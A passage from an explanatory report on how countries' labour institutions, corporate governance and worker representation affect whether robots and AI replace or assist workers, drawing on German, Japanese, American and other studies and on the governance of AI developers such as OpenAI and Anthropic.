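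Ageing also helps explain why some countries have more robots than others, which makes it a serious rival to the institutional explanation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that faster-ageing countries also develop more automation technology. Germany and Japan each have six major robot makers and the United States has one, which fits this finding. Acemoglu told MIT News that he thinks the link between ageing and automation is causal partly because it is strongest in the industries that ageing affects most and that have the most scope to automate.

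Ageing could affect both how many robots a country installs and how each robot affects jobs. A factory that installs a robot when a welder retires displaces nobody. The German and Japanese studies control for the age of the local workforce, which accounts for age differences between districts but not between countries. A comparison of three countries cannot show how much job protection, retirement and growing sales each contributed to the milder outcome in Germany and Japan.

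### Computers under different owners

Another way to separate the effects of a country's rules from those of its firms' habits is to compare plants in one country whose owners come from different countries. After 1995, productivity growth sped up in the United States but not in Europe, most of all in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade. One explanation was that firms in the United States had bigger markets and looser regulation. Another was that American companies managed computers better wherever they operated.

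Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared the two explanations in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), using a large panel of British workplaces owned by American multinationals, other multinationals or British firms. All operated under British law and hired from British labour markets. American-owned workplaces got more output from a given amount of computing than the others, including those owned by non-American multinationals, and the difference was greatest in the industries behind the American boom.

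Bloom and his colleagues also looked at takeovers, to check whether American multinationals had simply bought the best British workplaces. The workplaces American firms acquired had not been unusually good at using computers before the takeover. They improved afterward, while workplaces acquired by other multinationals did not. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of national averages, although American buyers might still have chosen workplaces that were about to improve for other reasons.

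Bloom and his colleagues then matched data on computers with interviews about management in seven European countries. The American advantage came mostly from how firms managed people. American firms promoted and rewarded strong performers more readily and were quicker to move or dismiss weak ones. A firm that reorganises around new software needs to change who does what, and these practices make that easier.

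The result partly supports the theory of national models. American firms plausibly learned to manage this way because American institutions allowed it, so institutions at home affected how the firms used a technology abroad. But if owners can bring their management habits to another country, local law constrains use less than the theory might suggest. Britain is an easy test of whether those habits transfer, because it is also a liberal economy, where an American manager can do much of what is possible at home. A takeover in Germany would be a harder test. The study also measured output rather than purpose, so it does not show whether the American owners used computers to replace staff or to help them.

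### Who programs the machine tool?

Numerically controlled machine tools provide more direct evidence about purpose. A machine tool cuts or grinds metal, and until the 1950s a skilled machinist guided it by hand. With *numerical control*, coded instructions guide the machine, and a firm can have either an engineer in an office or the machinist write those instructions.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied the American origins of the technology. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the recording then guided the machine as it made the rest. In numerical control, a programmer calculated the movements from a drawing, and the machinist only had to load the program and watch. The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts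 Institute of Technology to develop numerical control and later bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors, and record-playback gradually fell out of use.

Noble argued that numerical control won partly because managers wanted to take decisions away from the shop floor, and because military money let them ignore the cost. One objection is that the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that even an excellent machinist could hardly cut by hand, so there might have been no good manual work to record. This explains why the Air Force needed numerical control, but it doesn't explain as well why makers of simpler parts kept machinists from writing programs. Noble also found that managers often failed to get the control they wanted. Programs contained errors, metal varied and tools wore down, so factories still depended on machinists who knew when to intervene.

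By around 1980, cheap microprocessors had made it possible to write and correct programs at the machine tool itself. *Computerised Machine Tools, Manpower Consequences and Skill Utilisation* (Hartmann, Nicholas, Sorge and Warner, 1983) compared similar British and West German factories using these machines. The British factories more often kept programming in a separate planning department, while the German ones gave more of it to machine operators, many of whom had completed an apprenticeship. Factory size and batch size also affected how the work was divided in both countries, but a national difference remained among similar factories.

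This is close to what the theory predicts. An apprenticeship system supplies machinists who can learn to program, and a firm that expects to keep them has reason to teach them. Where few workers have these skills, a planning department is a sensible choice even for a manager who does not want to control workers. However, the sample was small, and its liberal economy was Britain rather than the United States. Comparing Noble's American factories of the 1950s with German ones from around 1980 would confuse national differences with changes in the machines.

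American practice also varied. Maryellen Kelley surveyed metalworking plants in the 1980s and found that operators were more likely to write programs in small, less bureaucratic plants. A country with many small workshops could therefore have more machinists who write programs, even if its labour law were no different. This composition effect also matters for Japan, where manufacturers such as Fanuc sold simple, inexpensive controls to many small firms.

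The sharpest contrast between the United States and Japan comes from Ramchandran Jaikumar's *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986). He studied 35 American and 60 Japanese *flexible manufacturing systems*, which link several numerically controlled machines under a central computer so that a factory can switch quickly between products. American managers used these systems for old-fashioned mass production. Their systems made an average of 10 different parts each, compared with 93 for the Japanese systems. For every new part that an American system took on in a year, a Japanese system took on 22.

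Jaikumar blamed management rather than the equipment, which was much the same in both countries. The Japanese firms put small teams of engineers on the factory floor and left them in charge after installation, and these engineers kept improving the programs. Eighteen of the Japanese systems, but none of the American ones, could run unattended for a time. The Japanese firms thus combined more skilled staff with more complete automation. Counting only the workers beside each machine would suggest that these firms cared more about replacing people, and would miss the engineers' continuing work on the programs.

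### Skills, diffusion and the comparison with AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, puts skills at the centre of his explanation of national success in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and computers, which can improve work in almost every industry. Ding argues that the gains go mainly to the country that spreads such a technology most widely, whereas many accounts of economic rivalry assume that the winner is the country that invents it or dominates the newest industry. In his account, spreading a technology widely depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

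In two of his cases, the apparent leader fell short. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through more of its economy, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But the United States trained more people in computing and used computers in more industries, and the Japanese challenge faded.

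Ding's argument makes the weak patent results less important, because even if liberal economies did invent more radically, that would not determine who gained most from the inventions. The argument also does not follow the usual typology of economies, because the useful skills change with the technology. German apprenticeships helped machinists program machine tools in 1980, but they may do little for a country that needs software engineers. Dauth and colleagues found that young Germans in districts with more robots moved away from apprenticeships and towards university, which suggests that a technology can weaken the institution that helped people adapt to it.

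Ding's theory is based on only a few historical cases, in which wars, market size and economic policy also differed. He uses it to explain economic growth rather than how technology is used. Two countries could adopt a technology equally widely while one used it to monitor workers and the other to train them. The machine-tool studies are better evidence of how technology was used, because they recorded who did which part of the job.

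The main difficulty with applying all these precedents to AI is that workers then had other jobs to go to. German manufacturers could keep a welder replaced by a robot because they had other work, much of it less routine, that robots could not do. Young people who found no factory job could start in business services. AI systems now do many of the tasks in those services and in skilled office work. An insurer that automates claims handling but wants to keep its claims handlers may find that the same software can also do the jobs it would have moved them to. Strong job protection would then cost the insurer far more than it cost the car makers.

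## Does control of the company change what its AI is for?

Whether the insurer keeps its claims handlers depends partly on who can dismiss its managers and what the law lets its directors value besides profit. Both vary between countries and between companies within a country.

### Who can dismiss the managers?

| Form of control | Who can dismiss top managers | What directors may lawfully pursue |
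|---|---|---|
| American company with dispersed shareholders | A board that shareholders elect | Shareholders' interests, with wide discretion over the means |
| German company with more than 2,000 employees | A supervisory board with equal numbers of shareholder and employee representatives | The interests of the enterprise, including its employees |
| Japanese company with cross-shareholdings | A board that shareholders elect, many of them business partners | The company's interests, which managers have often taken to include long-term employment |
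| Chinese state-owned company | The Communist Party and the state as owner | Commercial goals alongside party and state policy |
| Chinese private company | Its owners, subject to political pressure | Profit, within the limits of party and state policy |
| American public benefit corporation | A board that shareholders usually elect | A balance of profit, the interests of people affected and a stated public purpose |

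American directors have more legal freedom than people often assume. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts rarely second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith and on adequate information. A board may buy tools that help its staff rather than replace them if it believes shareholders will eventually gain, but it may not openly reject shareholder gain as a goal. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect its community-service culture against a minority shareholder, eBay. Pressure for quick savings therefore comes less from the law than from share-based pay, activist investors and the threat of takeover.

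A German company has an executive board that runs it and a supervisory board that appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them for good cause. *Board-level codetermination* is the legal right of workers to elect some members of the supervisory board. As Jäger and Schoefer (2026) explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, employees fill a third of the seats in firms with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where shareholders keep the tie-breaking vote. Worker directors can therefore question a plan to automate a department, but cannot block it if the shareholders' side is determined to pass it. Supervisory boards also deal mainly with large decisions, such as closing a call centre, so a monthly subscription to an AI assistant probably would not reach them.

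Japanese law resembles American law in letting shareholders remove directors by majority vote. But in the past, banks, suppliers and customers held one another's shares and usually backed the existing managers, who could then put growth and stable employment ahead of dividends. These holdings have shrunk since the 1990s, and foreign investors now own roughly 30 per cent of listed Japanese shares. Since 2015, Japan's corporate governance code has also pressed companies to justify the cross-shareholdings they keep.

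In China, shareholdings are a poor guide to who controls a company. The party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned companies, and their party committees discuss major decisions before the board does. Private companies must also accommodate a party organisation, but that organisation has no legal right to dismiss the chief executive. The state sometimes buys a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and with it one of three board seats. The authorities can also intervene without a stake, as they did in 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Comparing Chinese firms with and without a state share would therefore miss much of the state's influence on their use of AI, because both kinds of firm answer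 to the same regulators.

### What happened when German firms no longer needed worker directors

In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used a German reform to measure the effect of worker directors. Stock corporations once had to give workers a third of supervisory board seats. The reform abolished this requirement for companies incorporated after 10 August 1994, unless they had at least 500 employees, and kept it permanently for older ones. Two otherwise similar companies incorporated a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards.

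Older companies might differ from younger ones anyway, so Jäger and colleagues also used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change. The estimated effect of worker directors is

(older stock corporations − younger stock corporations) − (older limited companies − younger limited companies),

where each term is the average of an outcome such as wages. They found no sign that founders had timed their incorporation to avoid worker directors. They also repeated the analysis with imaginary reforms four and eight years later, to check that the method was not just picking up a difference in how the two kinds of company age.

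Worker representation raised the share of women on supervisory boards by 15 percentage points and reduced the share of members with noble titles. But it had no detectable effect on wages, and Jäger and Schoefer can rule out an increase of more than about 4 per cent. For comparison, American studies typically estimate that union members earn 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-members.

Pay inequality within firms, labour's share of revenue and the link between a firm's productivity and its pay did not change either. In both groups, a firm with 10 per cent higher output per worker, net of bought-in inputs, paid only about 0.9 per cent more. If worker directors do not change how a firm divides its gains in general, there is little reason to expect them to change how it divides the gains from AI. This counts against one prediction of the institutional theory, at least for boards where workers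 hold a third of the seats.

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with control rights would use up the firm's assets and that investors would stop supplying capital. Jäger and colleagues found no such decline in investment. Their first draft reported that firms with worker directors had 40 to 50 per cent more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery. They later claimed only that worker representation, "if anything", increases capital formation, so the original figure should not carry much weight.

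The first draft contains some evidence that the increase in capital per worker did not come from owners buying machines to replace employees who had gained influence. Employment did not fall, although that estimate is imprecise. Firms also did more of their production in-house, and their workforce shifted moderately towards skilled workers. The equipment therefore looks more like a complement to labour than a replacement for it, but it was not AI.

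The comparison also leaves out the companies that would matter most for AI. Boards differ by founding date only among firms with fewer than 500 employees, because larger firms must have worker directors regardless of when they were founded. Only 12 per cent of the stock corporations in the sample were listed on an exchange. A big insurer, where employees elect half the supervisory board, could behave differently.

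### Finland, France and ten national reforms

In 1991 Finland gave workers a right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees. Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju compared firms just above this size with smaller ones. Representation raised wages slightly and labour productivity somewhat more. They found no harm to investment or firms' survival. Firms also did not keep their workforce just below 150 to avoid the law, as they might have if representation were expensive.

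Finnish employers and workers negotiate how workers are represented, and they usually agree to share information rather than votes. Jäger and Schoefer think such designs may raise productivity without giving workers much more power over pay. If so, worker directors could affect how a company uses AI by telling managers which parts of a job a system does badly, even if they never win a vote.

France introduced worker directors in large firms in 2015. French labour relations are much more hostile than German or Finnish ones, so representation might have led to more boardroom conflict. But a 2025 study by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke found similarly small effects, according to Jäger and Schoefer.

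These studies compare firms, so they could miss effects on a whole economy. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy therefore examined ten major reforms, using data on 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019. They compared each reforming country with an average of other countries, weighted to match its path before the reform. They found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity growth or growth in GDP per head. The estimates are much less precise than those for firms, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

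Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for these small effects. Worker directors almost always hold a minority of votes. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so a formal right adds little. Worker directors also operate alongside industry-wide bargaining, strong labour law and fairly cooperative managers, which may already deal with the problems board seats would address.

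The French result is some evidence against the last explanation. If worker directors have little effect because labour relations are already cooperative, they should have more effect where relations are bad. But France also has strong labour law and wide bargaining coverage, which could also explain the result.

None of this research measures AI use. A firm can change which tasks it automates or how closely it monitors its staff without changing wages or capital. The German reform could still be used to study AI use, because its effect on older companies is permanent. Researchers could ask surviving firms founded shortly before and after August 1994 which AI systems they have bought, what managers measure with them and what happened to the staff. The firms' boards would differ for a reason unrelated to AI, though there may be too few surviving firms for a precise answer.

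### Who controls the AI developers?

The companies that build AI models fit the national types even less well. Several American ones have adopted structures designed to limit shareholders' power, the opposite of what one would expect in a typical liberal market economy.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board kept control when it created a business to raise money. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not make the employees stay, and without them it would have had little left to control.

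In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. Investors received ordinary shares, and the old cap on their profits was removed. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with state attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Initially, though, largely the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation provided little independent oversight in practice.

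Being a public benefit corporation does little by itself to hold a company to its mission. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit, so customers, workers and the general public cannot. The law therefore protects a board that gives up profit for the company's mission but puts little pressure on it to do so. A company can also drop the form, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

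Anthropic has added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to the corporate form. According to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that these shares initially let the trustees elect one of five directors and would let them elect a majority over time.

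Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders gave themselves a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed for the sale. They hold the share through a company they own. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's, and the share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Trust elects most directors, the founders in effect elect the rest, and public investors can decide almost nothing.

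The Trust's majority is also weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the board's seven seats in October 2026. The Trust controlled four, but one was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also considers the Trust a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its four sitting trustees are the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

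Reports conflict on whether the Trust can intervene directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the share filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the trust agreement is not public, but the only substantial power described on the filing's cover pages is choosing directors.

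Investors accepted these terms. Axios had suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the public benefit status might lead some of them to discount the stock. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the shares sold for $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Founder control is also increasingly common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Many of the firms that build a liberal economy's newest technology lack the dispersed, powerful shareholders that textbooks describe.

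A country's average form of corporate control is a poor guide to who controls its AI developers, because there are so few of them and they vary. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, while Microsoft's shares are spread among many investors. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, Alphabet. In France, Mistral's largest outside shareholder since 2025 has been ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the fund's founder controls both companies. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of its directors.

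Differences in who controls an AI company have not led to obviously different uses of the technology. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Leading AI companies with quite different owners are pursuing the same goal.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic gave a rare example of what its structure can achieve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve security and *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. No incident had prompted the decision, and he said the delay would continue if progress by January was not good enough,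 according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's corporate form made this decision easier, because public shareholders could not vote out the managers and the directors could defend the cost as part of the company's legal purpose. But there is no public evidence that the Trust asked for the delay. A founder with voting control of an ordinary company could also have ordered one, and a conventional board might have approved it to protect the company's reputation. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, perhaps because of other news, so the episode did little to test whether the structure can withstand angry investors.

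Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks but continued its research, so the delay probably gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the delay's length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The estimate covers only timing, and the delay would also be valuable if it kept thieves from stealing the model or made the model more reliable.

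Anthropic also promised to try to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure does not independently support Lifland's. They say the effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

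Competition limits how much any company can slow down alone. Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by pausing for six weeks while its rivals kept working, and a second delay would use up most of the rest. After that, further delay would mostly affect which company develops the technology first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies described the same pressure against slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow all developers.

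Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. He writes that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and accepts that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby encourages a race to develop AI as well as a race to improve safety, and that even the best safety standard is still far too low to justify faster development.

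Ownership did not predict who would publicly endorse a slowdown. After Amodei called for one in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. A foundation controlled OpenAI, an entrepreneur controlled xAI, and a listed corporation controlled Google DeepMind. A company gives up far less by endorsing a common rule than by slowing down alone, so their agreement is weak evidence of what each would do without one. Amodei now wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, considerably more than Anthropic's voluntary version would.

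## Do works councils and unions change whether AI replaces or assists workers?

A works council meets the employer every month and has legal rights over individual software systems, so it has a better chance than worker directors of affecting what an AI system does in a particular office. German employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they have to start the process themselves, and many never do. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) reports that 41 per cent of German workers had a council at their workplace in 2015. The share ranged from 9 per cent in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees to 89 per cent in those with more than 500.

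### What a German council can do about AI

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the works council a different degree of power at each stage of an AI project. Suppose an insurer with 800 employees in one workplace wants to use a language model to read claims and draft replies.

| Situation | The council's right | Who decides if the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Management plans to use AI | Information and consultation | Management |
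| The system monitors staff | Agreement before use | Conciliation committee |
| Management sets criteria for hiring, transfers or dismissals | Approval of the criteria, even if AI helped to draft them | Conciliation committee |
| Staff lack the skills for their changed work | Joint decision on training | Conciliation committee |
| Management reorganises a department | Negotiation over the plan | Management |
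| The reorganisation harms staff | Negotiation over compensation | Conciliation committee, above certain thresholds |
| Management dismisses an employee | Consultation and formal objection | Management, unless the employee wins in court |

Management must inform the council early enough for the council's suggestions to affect the plan. The council may call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Normally the council must show that it needs one, but since 2021 the Act has presumed the need whenever a council has to assess AI.

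The council's strongest right concerns monitoring. The Act covers technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance, and Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, applies this to any AI system that can monitor them. A claims system that logs who corrected which draft would probably qualify. If the insurer and its council cannot agree on the logs, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair votes only to break a tie. If management switches the system on before the dispute is settled, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

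Before every dismissal, management must tell the council its reasons, and a dismissal without this consultation is void. The council then has a week to object, for example because the claims handler could do another job in the company or could stay after reasonable retraining. The Act lets management go ahead despite the objection, although Findeisen and colleagues describe the objection as a veto that only a labour court can overrule. The objection strengthens the employee's position in court, and an employee who then sues can usually insist on staying in work until the case ends.

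The council cannot stop the insurer from deciding that it needs fewer claims handlers. It may propose shorter hours or retraining instead, and management must give reasons for rejecting the proposal. The council may not call a strike or interfere in the running of the business on its own authority. It can often force the company to compensate workers who lose out, which raises θ, the employer's share of the displacement cost in the automation rule. But if the change consists solely of job cuts, the council in a workplace of 800 can insist on compensation only when at least 80 people are to lose their jobs. The insurer could stay below that number or leave vacancies unfilled.

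Power over monitoring can still help save jobs indirectly. A council that could delay a system for months can offer quick consent in return for retraining or a promise of no dismissals. Findeisen and colleagues think this kind of leverage leads employers to cooperate even on matters outside the council's formal rights.

### Bargaining in the United States

Most American workers have no equivalent. About 6 per cent of private-sector employees belong to a union, and where there is no union, management can introduce an AI system without consulting anyone. A company that set up a German-style council on its own initiative would risk breaking the law, because the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to create or dominate a body that deals with them over working conditions. Congress wrote that rule in 1935 to stop companies from setting up unions that they controlled.

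Where most workers have chosen a union, a US employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. In 1964 the Supreme Court required a company to bargain over handing its maintenance work to a contractor. In 1981 it ruled that a company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons, although it must bargain over the effects on staff. Replacing claims handlers with AI resembles both cases, so it is uncertain whether the employer must bargain over that decision. If talks deadlock, the employer can generally impose its last offer, and the union can generally strike.

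American unions can win terms that no German works council could demand. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in 2025 that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Later that year, an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by publishing AI-written summaries of live political events and giving subscribers a tool that generated reports. The contract required 60 days' notice of certain AI uses and human oversight of AI in newsgathering.

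These unions directly limited what AI could be used for, but few American workers can shut down an industry as screenwriters and dockworkers can. The two countries therefore differ partly in how many workers are covered. German law gives moderate rights to a large minority of workers, while American law lets a few strong groups win a great deal and leaves most workers with nothing.

### Disputes in South Korea, Japan and China

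In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor said that no humanoid robot would enter the company's factories without the union's agreement. Hyundai had just announced plans to use the robots, starting at a plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no members. A company that operates in several countries can introduce a technology where workers have the least power to object, so strong unions may affect where automation happens more than whether it happens. Since March 2026, South Korean law has let unions start a lawful dispute over business decisions that affect working conditions.

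In 2020, a union at IBM's Japanese subsidiary complained to a labour commission that the company was using its Watson AI system in pay decisions without explaining how. In a 2024 settlement, IBM agreed to disclose the factors the system used. A German works council would have had a right to much of this information before the company started using the system.

China's only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, so workers there depend more on labour law than on bargaining. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The company argued that changed circumstances had made it impossible to carry out his contract. The arbitrators rejected this argument because the company had chosen to adopt AI, and they ruled the dismissal unlawful. Such a ruling raises θ without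 giving workers any say over what the company installs, so displaced workers can be protected without independent unions.

### What happened when German plants installed robots

Works councils' legal rights do not prove that councils change anything. The best evidence comes from industrial robots, because Findeisen and colleagues could follow individual workers before and after their plants automated. They linked a survey of robot use in German plants from 2014 to 2018 to social security records of jobs and pay. Their sample has 17,721 production workers in 718 plants.

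For each worker in a plant that installed its first robots between 2015 and 2018, they found a similar worker in a plant that had none. The two had similar pay, experience and plant size, and the same sex, occupational group and industry. Both also had a works council, or neither did. Findeisen and colleagues then compared the pairs from four years before the robots arrived to three years after. The estimated effect of a council during automation is

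(robot plants − matched plants, all with councils) − (robot plants − matched plants, all without councils),

where each term is the change in an outcome such as the share of workers still at their original plant.

Councils raised the share of workers who stayed with their employer by about 4 percentage points. Around 12 per cent of production workers normally left within three years, so the effect equals about a third of ordinary departures. Without a council, workers exposed to robots became up to 1 percentage point less likely to have any job. Workers aged 55 and over gained most from a council, because younger workers who left usually found other work. A council raised the older group's chance of having a job by 2 percentage points.

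Average pay did not change, which makes sense because councils do not negotiate wages, although they do influence workers' pay grades. Routine manual workers with a council earned about 3.5 per cent more after automation than those without, because they avoided a pay cut. The estimate for older workers is in the same direction but is too imprecise to rely on.

Councils increased retention only where workers were easy to replace. Findeisen and colleagues compared vacancies with job seekers in each plant's occupations and region, and found the effect came from the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy. Elsewhere, employers kept their staff with or without a council. National differences could therefore shrink when labour is scarce everywhere and grow in a recession, even if no country changes its laws.

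The comparison may be biased because plants with councils tend to be larger, more productive and better paying, and matching on size and pay may not remove every difference in how they are run. Findeisen and colleagues also calculated their margins of error as if each matched pair of workers were independent. Workers in the same plant share its orders and managers, so the true margins are probably wider.

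### Better robots and fewer new hires

Findeisen and colleagues also compared the plants themselves, using a much smaller sample and without claiming to have found causes. Plants with councils were as likely as the others to adopt robots and had as many robots per worker, but the share of their robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. Fenced robots are usually larger and more productive than the cheap ones designed to work next to people. Before adoption, output per worker was about 12 per cent higher in plants with councils than in those without. After adoption, it was about 30 per cent higher.

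This fits the prediction that firms that bear part of the cost of displacing workers will avoid automation with small gains. But the same reasoning implies that these firms should automate less often, and they did not. Councils may have led managers to buy better robots instead of none, or well-managed plants may tend both to buy better robots and to have councils. The productivity gap before adoption is estimated so imprecisely that its apparent growth could also be due to chance.

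Training followed a similar pattern. In ordinary years, the share of workers who received training was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils. The gap widened to about 15 points around the time plants adopted robots, then fell to 7. Each figure has a standard error of more than 5 points, so the timing of the increase is stronger evidence than its size.

The plants with councils had more of the robots that do a task alone and, if anything, fewer of those that work alongside people. Taken literally, these results do not fit the choice between replacing and assisting workers, because the plants automated tasks and retrained the workers who had done them. Findeisen and colleagues found no sign that councils changed why plants adopted robots, for example to improve a product or a production process.

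This protection may have made it harder for job seekers to find work. Total employment developed similarly in plants with and without councils, but those with councils hired fewer new people. Councils represent the current staff who elect them, not job seekers. This is consistent with the earlier finding that young Germans lost access to factory jobs in districts with many robots. An AI system that drafts a junior lawyer's documents could similarly reduce hiring at a firm, even if the firm dismisses nobody.

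### Do workers' representatives hold back new technology?

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* that, among more than 20,000 European workplaces in 2019, those with a union or council were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools such as big data analytics. This does not fit the frequent complaint from employers that consultation delays investment. The link was no stronger where there had been strikes, which counts against the idea that managers automate to weaken unions and councils. It was stronger where wage bargaining was highly centralised, which left workplace representatives with less influence over pay.

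Firms that favor new technology might also be the ones with active worker representatives. To separate the two, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian rule that gives workers the right to a representative body when their firm has more than 15 employees. Just above that size, representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points but had no significant effect on investment in robots. Firms with representation also trained more people and changed their production processes more often, while hiring, departures and the mix of workers stayed the same.

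The Italian result concerns small firms and depends on the type of technology and the statistical method. Other legal duties begin at the same firm size, although Belloc and colleagues tried to account for them. In Germany, Genz and colleagues found in 2019 that works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. Together, the studies provide little evidence that worker representation generally blocks technology, but they do not prove that it generally helps.

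Monitoring is a harder case because workers have more reason to object to it. In *Contested Transparency* (2023), Belloc and colleagues found that workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance. The result held across more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 countries, and also when they compared workplaces just above and below the legal size thresholds for representation.

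Their explanation is that monitoring gives managers information and discourages slacking, but employees who feel watched may lose their commitment to the job. As an invented example, suppose a system gains an employer €6,000 from better-organised work and €4,000 from the extra effort that discipline produces, but lower commitment costs €9,000 and the software costs €2,000. The employer would lose €1,000, so it does not buy the system. If a council limits how managers may use the data, the two gains fall to €5,000 and €2,000, and negotiation raises the €2,000 cost to €3,000. But because employees trust the rules, the loss from lower commitment falls to €3,000. The employer now gains €1,000 and buys the system.

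A strong right over monitoring could therefore lead to more monitoring of a milder kind. The survey recorded only whether a workplace used such analytics, not what managers could do with the results, so a warehouse that ranks named workers every hour and an office that studies anonymous totals would give the same answer. A count of monitoring systems in Germany and the United States would also leave out what managers can do with the results, which matters most to employees.

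### What German firms with councils want from AI

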